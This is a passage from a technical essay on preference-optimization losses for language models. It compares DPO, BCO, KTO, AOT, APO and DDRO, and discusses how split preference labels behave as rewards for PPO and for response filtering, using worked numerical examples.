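Subtracting the same number $\delta$ from both implied rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so the cross-entropy of the shifted rewards is still an upper bound on that loss. The two extra terms become $e^{-(u_w-\delta)}$ and $e^{u_l-\delta}$. Their product doesn't depend on $\delta$, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at the pair's midpoint, $\delta = (u_w+u_l)/2$. For rewards of 5 and 3, subtracting the midpoint of 4 gives 1 and −1, and the cross-entropy falls back to 0.627.

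For any shift, the distance between the two losses is

$$\text{cross-entropy} - \text{DPO loss} = \log\left(1 + \frac{\cosh(m-\delta)}{\cosh\big((u_w-u_l)/2\big)}\right)$$

where $m$ is the pair's midpoint and $\cosh z = (e^z+e^{-z})/2$. The function $\cosh$ is smallest at zero and grows exponentially in both directions. With $\delta=m$ the two losses never differ by more than log 2, or 0.693. Once the shift is far from the midpoint, each further unit of distance adds almost one unit to the gap.

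Splitting the data removes the pairing, so a developer can't compute each pair's midpoint. BCO instead uses a single shift for all examples, halfway between the average implied rewards of the desirable and undesirable pools. Jung and colleagues smooth this shift with a moving average over training steps.

The pooled shift works if every pair is at about the same level. But suppose a second prompt has implied rewards of −3 for its chosen response and −5 for its rejected one. The desirable pool now averages 1 and the undesirable pool −1, so the pooled shift is zero.

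| Implied rewards | DPO loss | Cross-entropy, no shift | Cross-entropy, pair's own midpoint | Cross-entropy, pooled shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 0.127 | 3.055 | 0.627 | 3.055 |
| −3 and −5 | 0.127 | 3.055 | 0.627 | 3.055 |

No other single shift would lower the total. Training pulls the first pair down and the second pair up, even though the model already ranks both correctly. At $\beta = 0.1$, an implied reward of 4 corresponds to a log-ratio of 40, which is large but possible for long responses.

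BCO therefore has the same weakness as KTO, whose reference point is also shared by all prompts. But their curves differ. KTO pushes a response that loses 55% of its comparisons down without limit, while BCO's updates for that response balance at 0.20 below the shift, since log(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20. The earlier answer about Norway's capital had a 70% chance of being good but got the True label only 45% of the time. With a shift of zero and $\beta = 0.1$, BCO would still wrongly make such an answer less likely, but the reduction would stop at a factor of about seven.

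The same curve makes BCO more sensitive to wrong labels. A desirable response with a log-ratio 50 below the reference point gets a weight of 0.099 in BCO and 0.0007 in KTO. Jung and colleagues recommend BCO to developers who want to treat all examples equally, which is sensible if the labels are reliable. Ethayarajh and colleagues got much worse results from KTO when they gave it a logarithmic curve, so whether the curve helps probably depends on the data and on the shift used with it.

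### Why zero is a poor reference point

A shift can help even if all prompts behave alike. The average implied reward of the reference model's own responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

which is zero at the start and negative once the model has changed. Jung and colleagues apply this to the training data by first fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses, so that the data roughly resemble its own output. The midpoint between the pools should then sink during training.

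Suppose the average reward has fallen to −2, with the chosen response at −1 and the rejected one at −3. Without a shift, cross-entropy raises the chosen response with a weight of $0.73\beta$ and lowers the rejected one with a weight of $0.05\beta$, so the net effect pulls both back towards the reference model. With the shift, both weights are $0.27\beta$.

Jung and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In training runs on the preference dataset Capybara, plain cross-entropy and KTO both stopped at a low KL divergence from the reference model, while BCO moved about as far from it as DPO did. KTO's reference point can't go below zero, and in a run with Llama-3.1-8B it fell to zero early and stayed there. Response lengths group the same way. For Llama-3.2-3B trained on UltraFeedback, responses averaged 326 tokens with DPO, 333 with BCO, 298 with KTO and 283 with plain cross-entropy.

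These results show that the shift makes training behave more like DPO, but the bound may not be the reason. The shift also allows the model to move further from the reference model. A lower $\beta$ might have done the same for plain cross-entropy, but Jung and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ and the same learning rate for every method in these runs.

### When the pools contain different prompts

The proof adds the losses of a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. It applies to two separate pools only if a developer can regroup their rows into such pairs, at least on average, so both pools need the same distribution of prompts. Freshly split pairs meet this condition automatically.

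Later processing can leave the good and bad pools with different mixes of topics. A developer might drop rejected responses that contain some error, which removes more of them from some topics than from others. Mixing in thumbs-up and thumbs-down data has a larger effect, because users' verdicts depend on what the model is good at. Random subsampling is mostly harmless. If a developer keeps one randomly chosen response from each pair, no prompt appears in both pools, but the pools still have the same mix of topics, and the bound holds for the population the prompts came from.

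Take the chatbot that writes well and codes badly, and suppose it collects these verdicts:

| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Weight on thumbs-down rows | Thumbs-down after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | 80 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Coding prompts | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |

Without weights, the model mostly learns which writing to produce and which code to avoid. It can move probability from the code that users disliked to other code that nobody has rated. It can't make all code less likely, since its probabilities for each coding prompt must add up to one.

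In the first version of their paper, from April 2024, Jung and colleagues correct for this by weighting each thumbs-down row. The weight is the density ratio $p_+(x)/p_-(x)$, where $p_+(x)$ and $p_-(x)$ are the prompt's frequencies in the desirable and undesirable pools. In the example, writing makes up 80% of one pool and 20% of the other, so its weight is 4. Real prompts rarely repeat, so the ratio has to be estimated. By Bayes' rule,

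$$\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)} = \frac{P(\text{up}\mid x)}{P(\text{down}\mid x)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{down})}{P(\text{up})}$$

so a classifier that predicts the label from the prompt alone is enough. If it can't do better than the overall frequencies, every weight is 1.

The correction makes estimates less precise. In the example, 20 of the 100 weighted thumbs-down rows carry most of the weight, so the estimates are about as precise as 31 equally weighted rows would give. The correction also can't help with a topic that has no thumbs-down rows. It adjusts only the mix of prompts, so the writing and coding pairs can still have different levels of implied reward, in which case the pooled shift can't suit both.

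The first version tested the idea by varying the share of prompts present in both pools, and by simulating thumbs data from UltraFeedback.

The version that Jung and colleagues published at the ACL conference in 2025 drops density-ratio weighting and the experiments on it, so BCO there means only cross-entropy with the reward shift. The statistical argument for the weights is standard and still holds, but there is little evidence that they improve language models.

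### Thumbs labels made from scores

The published version instead tests BCO on HelpSteer2, whose responses have helpfulness scores. Jung and colleagues took 7,221 pairs with unequal scores and trained DPO on them. For BCO and KTO, they gave each of the same 14,442 responses a thumbs-up if it had the top score of 4 and a thumbs-down if it scored lower. This differs from splitting because a response that scored 3 gets a thumbs-down even if it beat its partner.

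The resulting pools don't cover the same prompts. Two responses with the top score would be a tie, so each pair contains at most one thumbs-up. Since 38.65% of the responses are labelled thumbs-up, about 5,582 pairs have one label of each kind, and the remaining 1,639 have two thumbs-down. Those 1,639 pairs supply 37% of the undesirable pool, and their prompts don't appear in the desirable pool. Jung and colleagues oversampled the thumbs-up rows to balance the totals, but this doesn't change the mix of prompts within either pool.

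Although a fifth of the pairs lacked shared prompts, BCO still beat DPO on all four models tested, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, with GPT-4o as the judge. KTO beat DPO only on the two small ones. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, were 31.4% for BCO, 29.5% for DPO and 27.8% for KTO, with margins of error of about two points.

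The comparison between BCO and DPO changes the labels as well as the loss. DPO trained the model to prefer a response that scored 2 to one that scored 1, while BCO trained it to avoid both. BCO's advantage may therefore come from information about absolute quality, which split pairs don't provide. Running BCO on the same pairs, with every chosen response labeled good and every rejected one bad, would have shown how much of the advantage came from the loss.

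KTO had the same labels as BCO, which makes that comparison cleaner, but it may not have been fair. The paper's appendix reports that $\lambda_U$, KTO's weight on undesirable responses, was set to 1.58 to offset the imbalance. Undesirable responses were already the majority, so this would have given them two and a half times the total weight of the desirable ones. Unless $\lambda_U$ is a misprint for $\lambda_D$, the weight on desirable responses, KTO was at a disadvantage.

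### Sorting the pools

AOT, from *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024), drops the shared number. It trains the model until the implied rewards of the desirable pool are higher as a whole distribution than those of the undesirable pool. "Higher" here means first-order stochastic dominance, which requires every quantile of the desirable pool's rewards, including the lowest tenth, the median and the top tenth, to be at least as high as the same quantile of the undesirable pool's.

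Comparing averages would be a weaker test. A pool with rewards of 10 and −4 has a higher average than one with rewards of 1 and 0, but doesn't dominate the second pool, because its lower reward, −4, is below the second pool's lower reward, 0.

To measure how far a batch is from dominance, AOT sorts the implied rewards in each pool and matches them by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. It then applies a penalty to each difference. Consider three pairs:

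| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 1 | −3 | 4 |

Sorting gives −2, 1, 4 for the chosen responses and −3, 0, 1 for the rejected ones. The differences by rank are 1, 1 and 3. All three are positive, so the desirable pool dominates the undesirable one, even though the model ranks pair B in the wrong order.

The method's name comes from optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. The computation is normally hard, but *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) lists closed-form solutions as an advantage of the one-dimensional case. Implied rewards are single numbers, so this case applies, and matching them by rank minimizes the total penalty for any convex penalty on the differences.

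The original pairing is one of those matchings, so AOT's loss cannot exceed DPO's if a batch contains both halves of every pair and the penalty is DPO's logistic curve. DPO's loss always lies between AOT's and cross-entropy's. In the example, the average loss per pair is 0.23 for AOT, 0.73 for DPO and 1.50 for cross-entropy, with or without the pooled shift.

A very low cross-entropy guarantees a low DPO loss, so the model must rank nearly all the pairs correctly. A low AOT loss doesn't guarantee that any particular pair is ranked correctly, as pair B shows. AOT still raises B's chosen response, but with a weight of $0.27\beta$ instead of DPO's $0.88\beta$.

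AOT does better than BCO on the two prompts that made the pooled shift useless. The chosen responses have implied rewards of 5 and −3, and the rejected ones 3 and −5. Sorting matches 5 with 3 and −3 with −5, which restores the original pairs and so gives DPO's loss of 0.127. Sorting restores the pairs whenever the prompts' levels differ by more than the rewards of responses to the same prompt, because the prompts then fall in the same order in both pools. When levels differ less, as with prompts A, B and C, sorting tends to match responses to different prompts.

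The advantage disappears if the pools have different prompts. Suppose only the chosen response at 5 and the rejected one at −5 remain. The difference is 10 and the loss is almost zero, even though the model has learned nothing about which answer to either prompt is better. Melnyk and colleagues also use AOT on data of this kind, taken from two datasets with one scored response per prompt. They add up each response's scores for attributes such as safety and helpfulness, then put responses above the median in the desirable pool and those below it in the undesirable pool. Easy prompts will then be more common in the desirable pool, and AOT has no step that corrects for this.

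### Paired AOT and the size of the batch

Melnyk and colleagues also define a version of AOT for whole pairs. For each pair, it computes a margin, which is the log of the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's, under both the trained model and the reference model. The distribution of the trained model's margins has to dominate the distribution of the reference model's.

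Each margin compares two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt baseline cancels as it does in DPO. AOT then sorts the margins across pairs. Suppose the reference model's margins are 5 for one pair and −1 for another, and training changes them to 2 and 6. After sorting, the trained model's margins of 2 and 6 exceed the reference model's −1 and 5, so the trained model dominates even though its margin on the first pair fell by 3. DPO would penalize that fall. Unlike unpaired AOT, paired AOT keeps the two responses in each pair together, but it lets a gain on one pair offset a loss on another.

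Gradient descent can't handle the abrupt change in order when two values cross, so Melnyk and colleagues sort first, hold the matching fixed while computing the gradient, and sort again at the next step. They also tried a smooth approximation to sorting. Of the three penalties they compared, the logistic one worked best.

Batch size matters more for AOT than for most losses, because AOT can match a response only with others in its batch. Melnyk and colleagues prove that, if rewards are bounded, the expected excess violation of dominance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. In their experiments, AlpacaEval scores rose with batch size, up to the 35 samples per processor that their hardware allowed.

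The improvement from larger batches is a little surprising if the aim is to imitate DPO. Unpaired AOT is identical to DPO when a batch contains only the two halves of one pair, and larger batches allow more matches between different prompts. On complete UltraFeedback pairs, the unpaired version scored slightly higher than the paired one. Larger batches also reduce gradient noise, which could explain the improvement with batch size regardless of the matching.

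### Anchoring at zero

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, start from a different complaint about DPO. A model can lower DPO's loss by raising the chosen response, by lowering the rejected one, or by moving both in the same direction at different speeds. Their Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) fixes the directions. The variant called APO-zero has the loss

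$$-\sigma(u_w) + \sigma(u_l)$$

which always raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues present it as a loss for pairs, but each response has its own term, so it works equally well on split rows. Hugging Face's KTO trainer offers it in that form.

APO-zero is, up to a constant, KTO with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. That version did slightly worse than standard KTO in Ethayarajh and colleagues' ablation. The two losses coincide when KTO's reference point falls to zero during training, as it did in Jung and colleagues' run. APO-zero is therefore a simpler KTO that needs no mismatched texts, but it doesn't replace the missing partner.

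The other variant, APO-down, does need whole pairs. It makes the chosen response less likely while increasing its lead over the rejected one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed it for models that are already better than their training data. If chosen responses score about 8 out of 10, rejected ones 6 and the model's own responses 9, making the chosen responses more likely could make the model worse. They estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of UltraFeedback's winning responses. A developer who splits such data labels those winners True, and every loss for split rows tends to make them more likely. With whole pairs, the model can learn to make both responses less likely and still learn which is better.

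### Measuring the distance between the pools

BCO, KTO and APO-zero can be described in the same way. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) interpret alignment losses as estimates of a divergence, a measure of how different the desirable and undesirable distributions are, in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*. In their slides, KTO estimates the total variation distance and BCO the Jensen-Shannon divergence. DPO matches neither, so they define a new divergence for it.

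Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of responses. If polite answers have a probability of 70% in the desirable pool and 40% in the undesirable pool, and no other set of responses differs more, the total variation is 0.3. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much a response reveals, on average, about which pool it came from.

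Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, write the general recipe as

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{+}\big[g(u)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{-}\big[f^*(g(u))\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_+$ and $\mathbb{E}_-$ are averages over the two pools. The convex function $f$ defines the divergence, $f^*$ is derived from $f$, and $g$ is an increasing function that maps the implied reward into the domain of $f^*$. If $u$ can be any function of prompt and response, the lowest value of $L$ is minus the divergence.

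For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, $g(u) = \log 2 + \log\sigma(u)$ and $f^*(t) = -\log(2-e^t)$. Substituting gives $f^*(g(u)) = -\log 2 - \log\sigma(-u)$, and so

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_+\big[\log\sigma(u)\big] - \mathbb{E}_-\big[\log\sigma(-u)\big] - \log 4$$

This is the cross-entropy minus a constant. If the pools are identical, the lowest possible cross-entropy is log 4, or 1.386, which is what a classifier gets by guessing. If the pools have no response in common, the lowest possible cross-entropy is zero. For the three responses with rewards of 2, 0 and −2 and equally likely opponents, the divergence between the pools is 0.235, so the cross-entropy can't go below 1.152.

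A language model usually can't reach even that value, because its probabilities must add up to one, which limits the implied rewards it can produce. With $\beta = 1$, the cross-entropy in this example stops at about 1.18. The loss then gives an estimate of about 0.20 for the divergence, which is too low.

The recipe also gives the reward that each loss would produce with unlimited data and no constraint. This reward is always a function of the density ratio between the good and bad pools. For split pairs, that ratio equals the odds that a response beats a random opponent.

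| Divergence | Strong response (true reward 2) | Middle response (true reward 0) | Weak response (true reward −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon (BCO) | 1.31 | 0 | −1.31 |
| Reverse KL | 1.31 | 0 | −1.31 |
| KL | 2.31 | 1 | −0.31 |
| Hellinger | 0.66 | 0 | −0.66 |
| Pearson | 5.42 | 0 | −1.46 |
| Total variation (KTO) | no upper limit | undetermined | no lower limit |

All the losses rank the responses in the same order, but none produces the true gaps of 2 and 2. Choosing a different divergence can stretch or compress the rewards but can't, in general, recover the true ones. The middle response's odds of winning are about 3.3 to 1 when most opponents are weak and about 0.3 to 1 when most are strong, though its quality is the same. No fixed function of the odds can turn both numbers into the same reward. This limit applies to every loss of this form because such a loss depends on the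 data only through the two pools.

The same view is a reason to change the data instead of the loss, since heavily overlapping pools leave little difference to learn from. For safety training, Haldar, Wang and colleagues recommend replacing ordinary preference data with datasets that contrast compliance with refusal, and they support this with theory and experiments. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82% of the chosen responses were unsafe, so the two pools differ little in safety whichever divergence the loss uses.

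### Aiming for the desirable pool itself

*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (DDRO; Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) uses the density ratio to train the model to match the distribution of desirable responses, $p_+(y \mid x)$, whereas the losses above reweight the reference model by some function of the ratio.

They assume that the reference model wrote all the responses and that a fixed share $t$ of them is desirable for every prompt, so that $\pi_{\text{ref}} = t\,p_+ + (1-t)\,p_-$. Dividing by $p_+$ and rearranging gives

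$$\frac{p_-}{p_+} = \frac{1}{1-t}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{p_+} - t\right)$$

DDRO puts the trained model in place of $p_+$ on the right and adjusts it until the result matches the ratio between the pools. Higuchi and Suzuki's implementation again uses a logistic loss for this match. They prove that with enough data the trained model converges to $p_+$, whether or not people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In practice, they add a KL penalty to keep the model from losing what it learned in earlier training.

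The assumption of a fixed share is unrealistic for thumbs data. Suppose 80% of the answers to an easy prompt are good, but only 20% of the answers to a hard one are. Suppose also that the labels are always right and that a developer sets $t$ to the average of 0.5. The formula then requires the model to double the probability of good answers to both prompts, from 80% to an impossible 160% for the easy prompt and from 20% to only 40% for the hard one.

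If both responses came from the reference model, split pairs satisfy the assumption exactly, because half the rows for every prompt are desirable by construction. But DDRO then learns something more modest than the guarantee suggests. Each desirable response is the better of two random responses, so a model that matches the desirable pool behaves like drawing two responses from the reference model and keeping the better one. No response can become more than twice as likely as before. In the three-response example, the probability of the strong response rises from 33% to 53%, whereas the ideal model for the true rewards at $\beta = 1$ produces it 87% of the time.

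DDRO's guarantee holds even for cyclic preferences, which a Bradley-Terry model can't represent. But it only guarantees reaching the desirable pool, which after a split still includes every poor response that beat a worse one. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* addresses the corresponding problem in the undesirable pool. Its loss, C-BPO, subtracts an estimated "positive bias" from the negative examples, much as Feng and colleagues' corrected risk subtracts a fraction of the opposite loss. Both corrections require knowing how much of a pool is mislabelled, which can't be determined from comparisons alone.

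## Do split labels make good rewards for PPO?

KTO and similar methods train a language model directly on labeled responses. PPO requires a numerical reward for each response, which a developer can get from split pairs in two ways. The developer can assign +1 to every chosen response and −1 to every rejected one, and train on those same responses. Or the developer can train a classifier on the split labels and use its score as the reward for any response, including new ones.

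### How PPO uses a reward

In ordinary PPO, the language model writes responses and a reward model scores them. An extra part of the network, the value function, predicts the score from the text so far. The advantage $A$ is how much better the outcome was than this prediction. For each token (a word or piece of a word), let $q$ be the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under the copy of the model that wrote the response. PPO maximizes

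$$\min\big(qA,\; \mathrm{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where clip moves any value outside the range to the nearer end. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, PPO stops pushing up a token with a positive advantage once the token is 20% more likely than before. The model then writes new responses, the copy catches up, and the cycle repeats, so the model can move a long way in small steps.

### Fixed rewards of +1 and −1

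Ethayarajh and colleagues kept this objective but removed the cycle. Their offline version of PPO trains only on the responses in the preference dataset and always uses the reference model as the old copy. Because the old copy is never updated, they let the model move further from it, clipping the ratio at 0.25 and 4 instead of 0.8 and 1.2. They also added a KL penalty and stopped the value function's errors from changing the language model. They acknowledge that calling this PPO is "somewhat imprecise".

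If the advantages are exactly +1 and −1, the objective gives each token the following push on its log-probability, before the KL penalty:

| Token's probability relative to the reference model | Upward push if chosen | Downward push if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 0.1 | 0 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 |
| 3 times | 3 | 3 |
| 10 times | 0 | 10 |

Offline PPO pushes down very strongly on a rejected token that has become ten times more likely, whereas KTO gives almost no weight to an undesirable response far above its reference point. Good responses mislabeled as undesirable therefore do more harm in offline PPO than in KTO.

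The fixed rewards are convenient because each prompt has one +1 and one −1, so its average reward is zero and the value function has no prompt baseline to learn. Over many comparisons, a response's average reward is twice its chance of winning, minus one. If all opponents are equally likely, the three responses with true rewards of 2, 0 and −2 get average rewards of 0.58, 0 and −0.58.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared offline PPO with DPO on four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. They trained all seven on a mixture of three preference datasets, HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. GPT-4 judged whether each model's answers were better than the responses used for its earlier supervised fine-tuning. Offline PPO did as well as DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it did significantly worse. Offline PPO was also sensitive to its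 settings and sometimes unstable, though less so than ordinary PPO.

Offline PPO tied on six of the seven models, but four of those ties are weak evidence. Those four models had at most 7 billion parameters, and no method improved much on supervised fine-tuning at that scale, so they could hardly have shown a difference. Of the three larger models, offline PPO tied on two and lost on the largest. The experiment also didn't test learned rewards, so it doesn't show whether a reward model would have done better than fixed labels.

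Freezing the reference model may have limited the method's performance. Liu and colleagues got better results on fixed datasets when they updated it, although this alone did not match training on fresh responses.

A more basic limitation is that fixed rewards exist only for responses someone has already compared. Ordinary PPO learns from responses the model has just written, so it needs a reward model to score them.

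### A classifier as the reward model

A classifier trained on split labels distorts the gaps between rewards, but Sun and colleagues argue that getting the order right, which they call order consistency, is enough. Their argument for training on separate rows is short. If a classifier labels both halves of a pair correctly, it must also rank the pair correctly, so a ranking error requires at least one labeling error:

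$$P(\text{pair ranked wrongly}) \le P(\text{chosen response mislabeled}) + P(\text{rejected response mislabeled})$$

If the classifier mislabels 5% of chosen responses and 5% of rejected ones, it ranks at most 10% of pairs wrongly.

This union bound is valid but loose. In the three-response example, even the best possible classifier disagrees with 31% of the labels, because the middle response wins only half its comparisons. The bound on its misranked pairs is therefore 62%, but its scores disagree with the judge on only 22% of pairs, counting each tie as half a disagreement. The bound helps explain why classification can work, but it guarantees little on realistic data.

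Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels will mostly agree with the true order. The theorem requires the model to disagree with fewer than 15% of the labels. On average, no model can match noisy labels more often than the true order does, so the theorem can't apply if more than 15% of the labels are wrong. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If their errors were independent, each was wrong about 16% of the time, which is just over the limit.

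### What 12,000 runs found

The experiments by Sun and colleagues are better evidence than the theorems. They generated responses to prompts from the helpful and harmless halves of HH, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning. In place of human judges, they used existing public reward models, which they call golden reward models. To imitate human error, they set the chance of a correct label to $\sigma(k\,\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two golden scores and $k$ is the annotator's skill.

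They then trained three kinds of reward model on fixed numerical summaries of the text: a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same network trained as a classifier, and a classifier built from decision trees (LightGBM). Over 12,000 runs, they varied the labels, the amount of data and the way responses were paired. To test a reward model, they generated 500 responses to each of more than 2,000 test prompts, used the reward model to pick one, and measured how much the golden score improved.

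| What they varied | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong labels | 5% to 38%, with 40,000 pairs | Bradley-Terry was better below 10%, and classifiers lost less as errors increased |
| Number of pairs | 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000, with $k=1$ | Classifiers were better throughout |
| Pairing within a prompt | Random, two middling responses of ten, or the best and worst of ten | Two middling responses often gave a useless reward model |

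By this measure, splitting is a reasonable choice for human labels, which are probably wrong more than 10% of the time. The results on the number of pairs are weaker extra evidence than they seem, because $k=1$ is a noisy setting in which the classifiers already did better. Sun and colleagues also used one default configuration for every run, so tuning might have narrowed the differences.

The test also favors classifiers because choosing the best of 500 responses to one prompt depends only on the order of their scores. The prompt baseline and the gaps between scores, which splitting distorts, don't matter. Sun and colleagues chose this test partly because PPO would have required fine-tuning a separate language model for each run. Their results therefore support split labels for picking the best of many responses, but not necessarily for PPO, which uses more than the order.

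### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues also question whether the two responses in a comparison need to share a prompt. Responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality, and larger differences are easier to judge. In the earlier example, the difference in quality had variance 2 within a prompt and 10 across prompts. If $k=1$, annotators would correctly label about 73% of same-prompt pairs and 84% of cross-prompt pairs.

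In the experiments, cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models than random same-prompt comparisons. They helped most when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality and made little difference when developers could pair the best response with the worst. The score gaps between randomly chosen responses were about as small as those between responses deliberately chosen to be similar.

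Cross-prompt comparisons have another advantage for split labels. They make the labels measure quality on one scale, because every response is compared with the same pool of responses. For example, 80% of answers to the prompt about Norway's capital are good, compared with 20% for the difficult proof. If responses are compared only within prompts, a good answer about Norway gets the True label 60% of the time and a good proof gets it 90% of the time. If the pool is drawn equally from both prompts, a good answer to either gets it 75% of the time and a bad answer to either gets it 25% of the time.

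All this assumes that judges can compare responses to different prompts, such as a proof and an answer about Norway, as reliably as they compare two proofs. A golden reward model can compare them by subtracting one score from the other, but if it learned from same-prompt pairs, its scores may not share a common scale across prompts. It is much less clear whether a person could make the comparison, or how they would interpret the question.

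### When a baseline error cancels

Suppose a reward model gives two responses to a prompt scores of 7 and 6, and an equally good reward model has a prompt baseline 5 points lower, so it gives them 2 and 1. Whether this matters depends on the next step:

| What the developer does | Scores of 7 and 6 | Scores of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the better response | Keeps the first | Keeps the first |
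| Subtract the prompt's own average | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| Subtract an average of 1 over all prompts | 6 and 5 | 1 and 0 |
| Clip scores to between −5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 2 and 1 |
| Keep every response scoring above 3 | Keeps both | Keeps neither |

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, samples several responses to each prompt and standardizes their rewards within that group. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that GRPO therefore doesn't need rewards to share a common scale across prompts.

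Centering also clarifies what order alone can guarantee. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on predicting coding agents' rewards before they finish a task, rewrites a group-centered update as a sum over pairs. In simplified form, if $g_i$ is the direction that makes response $i$ more likely and $m$ is the number of responses, then

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,g_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j)$$

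The prompt baseline no longer appears. If the rewards are in the right order, every pair contributes with the right sign, and errors in the gaps between rewards only change how much each pair counts. The total can still point in a somewhat different direction, because some pairs count too much and others too little.

Errors in the reward gap between two responses matter more when the KL penalty is weak. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that policy optimization can magnify small reward errors. At $\beta = 0.05$, for example, an error of 0.2 in the gap changes the ideal probability ratio of the two responses by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55.

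PPO usually relies on its value function to remove each prompt's baseline from the reward, which works only once the value function has learned that baseline. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that PPO, unlike DPO, makes different updates if the prompt baselines change while the initial value function stays the same.

Errors in the value function's baseline mostly add noise, at least while the model trains on its own fresh samples. Suppose the model gives two answers equally often, with rewards of 1 and −1. With no baseline error, each sample pushes the log of the ratio between their probabilities toward the better answer by 0.5. If the value function is 4 too low, the rewards are effectively 5 and 3. A sample of the better answer then pushes by 2.5 in the right direction, and a sample of the worse one pushes by 1.5 in the wrong direction. The average is still 0.5 toward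 the better answer, but half the samples push the wrong way. PPO's clipping and repeated use of the same samples can turn some of this noise into bias.

In offline training the averages don't cancel, because the model's probabilities don't determine how often each response appears. Rewards of 5 and 3 would make both responses in a pair more likely. Fixed rewards of +1 and −1 avoid this.

### When a baseline error does not cancel

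Many developers normalize rewards over a whole batch or filter responses from many prompts with one threshold. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much scores vary between prompts. On HelpSteer, a dataset of responses rated for helpfulness, differences between prompts accounted for 45% to 65% of the variance in scores from 18 public reward models and judges, compared with 26% for human ratings. On HelpSteer2, they accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance for six reward models and essentially none for human ratings.

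Dividing rewards by their standard deviation over all prompts would then shrink the differences within a prompt. If differences between prompts' baselines made up 45% to 65% of the variance, the differences within a prompt would be 26% to 41% smaller than if every prompt had the same baseline. When the division happens before the KL penalty is applied, it has the same effect as raising $\beta$. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, a 41% reduction lowers the ideal model's probability of giving the strong response from 87% to 71%. A developer can compensate by lowering $\beta$, since the factor is the same for every prompt in the batch. Clipping is worse, because once two different scores have both been clipped to 5, no later adjustment can recover the difference between them.

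Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested filtering by scoring HelpSteer responses with six reward models, keeping the top 30% and looking up their human ratings, which run from 0 to 4. The selected responses averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then adjusted each score by subtracting the model's average score for separately generated responses to the same prompt. This left the ranking of responses to each prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

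A prompt baseline can therefore contain useful information, even if the training loss doesn't constrain it. The three models trained on pairs lost 0.15 to 0.33 points from the subtraction, and the three trained on ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15. A neural network's scores must have some level for each prompt, and apparently that level is often higher for prompts that get better answers. The levels were still far from ideal, since choosing the right number of responses from each prompt, without changing any within-prompt order, could have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Fixing the order as well would have added only about 0.05 more.

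Split labels probably make a classifier worse at this kind of filtering. Half the labels for every prompt are True, so a classifier that uses the prompt well learns to center its scores near zero for each prompt. This centering should help PPO while its value function is still inaccurate, but it also removes the score differences between prompts that made the raw scores useful for selection.

A training experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski supports this concern. They trained small reward models on four rated responses per prompt and split the squared error into two parts, one for differences within the prompt and one for the prompt's average rating. Some models learned the correct averages, some learned averages shuffled between prompts, and some had no target for the average:

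| 1.7-billion-parameter models | Pairs ranked correctly | Mean rating of selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 75.3% | Highest |
| No target for the average | 76.1% | 0.118 points lower |

The model that ranked responses best within prompts was worse at selecting them across prompts. Models with shuffled averages selected responses 0.111 points below the correct ones. Split labels resemble a target in which every prompt has the same average, which the experiment didn't test. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because in a preliminary attempt, fine-tuning language models on the differently filtered data produced no difference in results.

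Fixed thresholds are also hard to reuse on a new dataset. For five of the six reward models, a score cutoff that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of responses in HelpSteer2.

### Training on ratings or on differences

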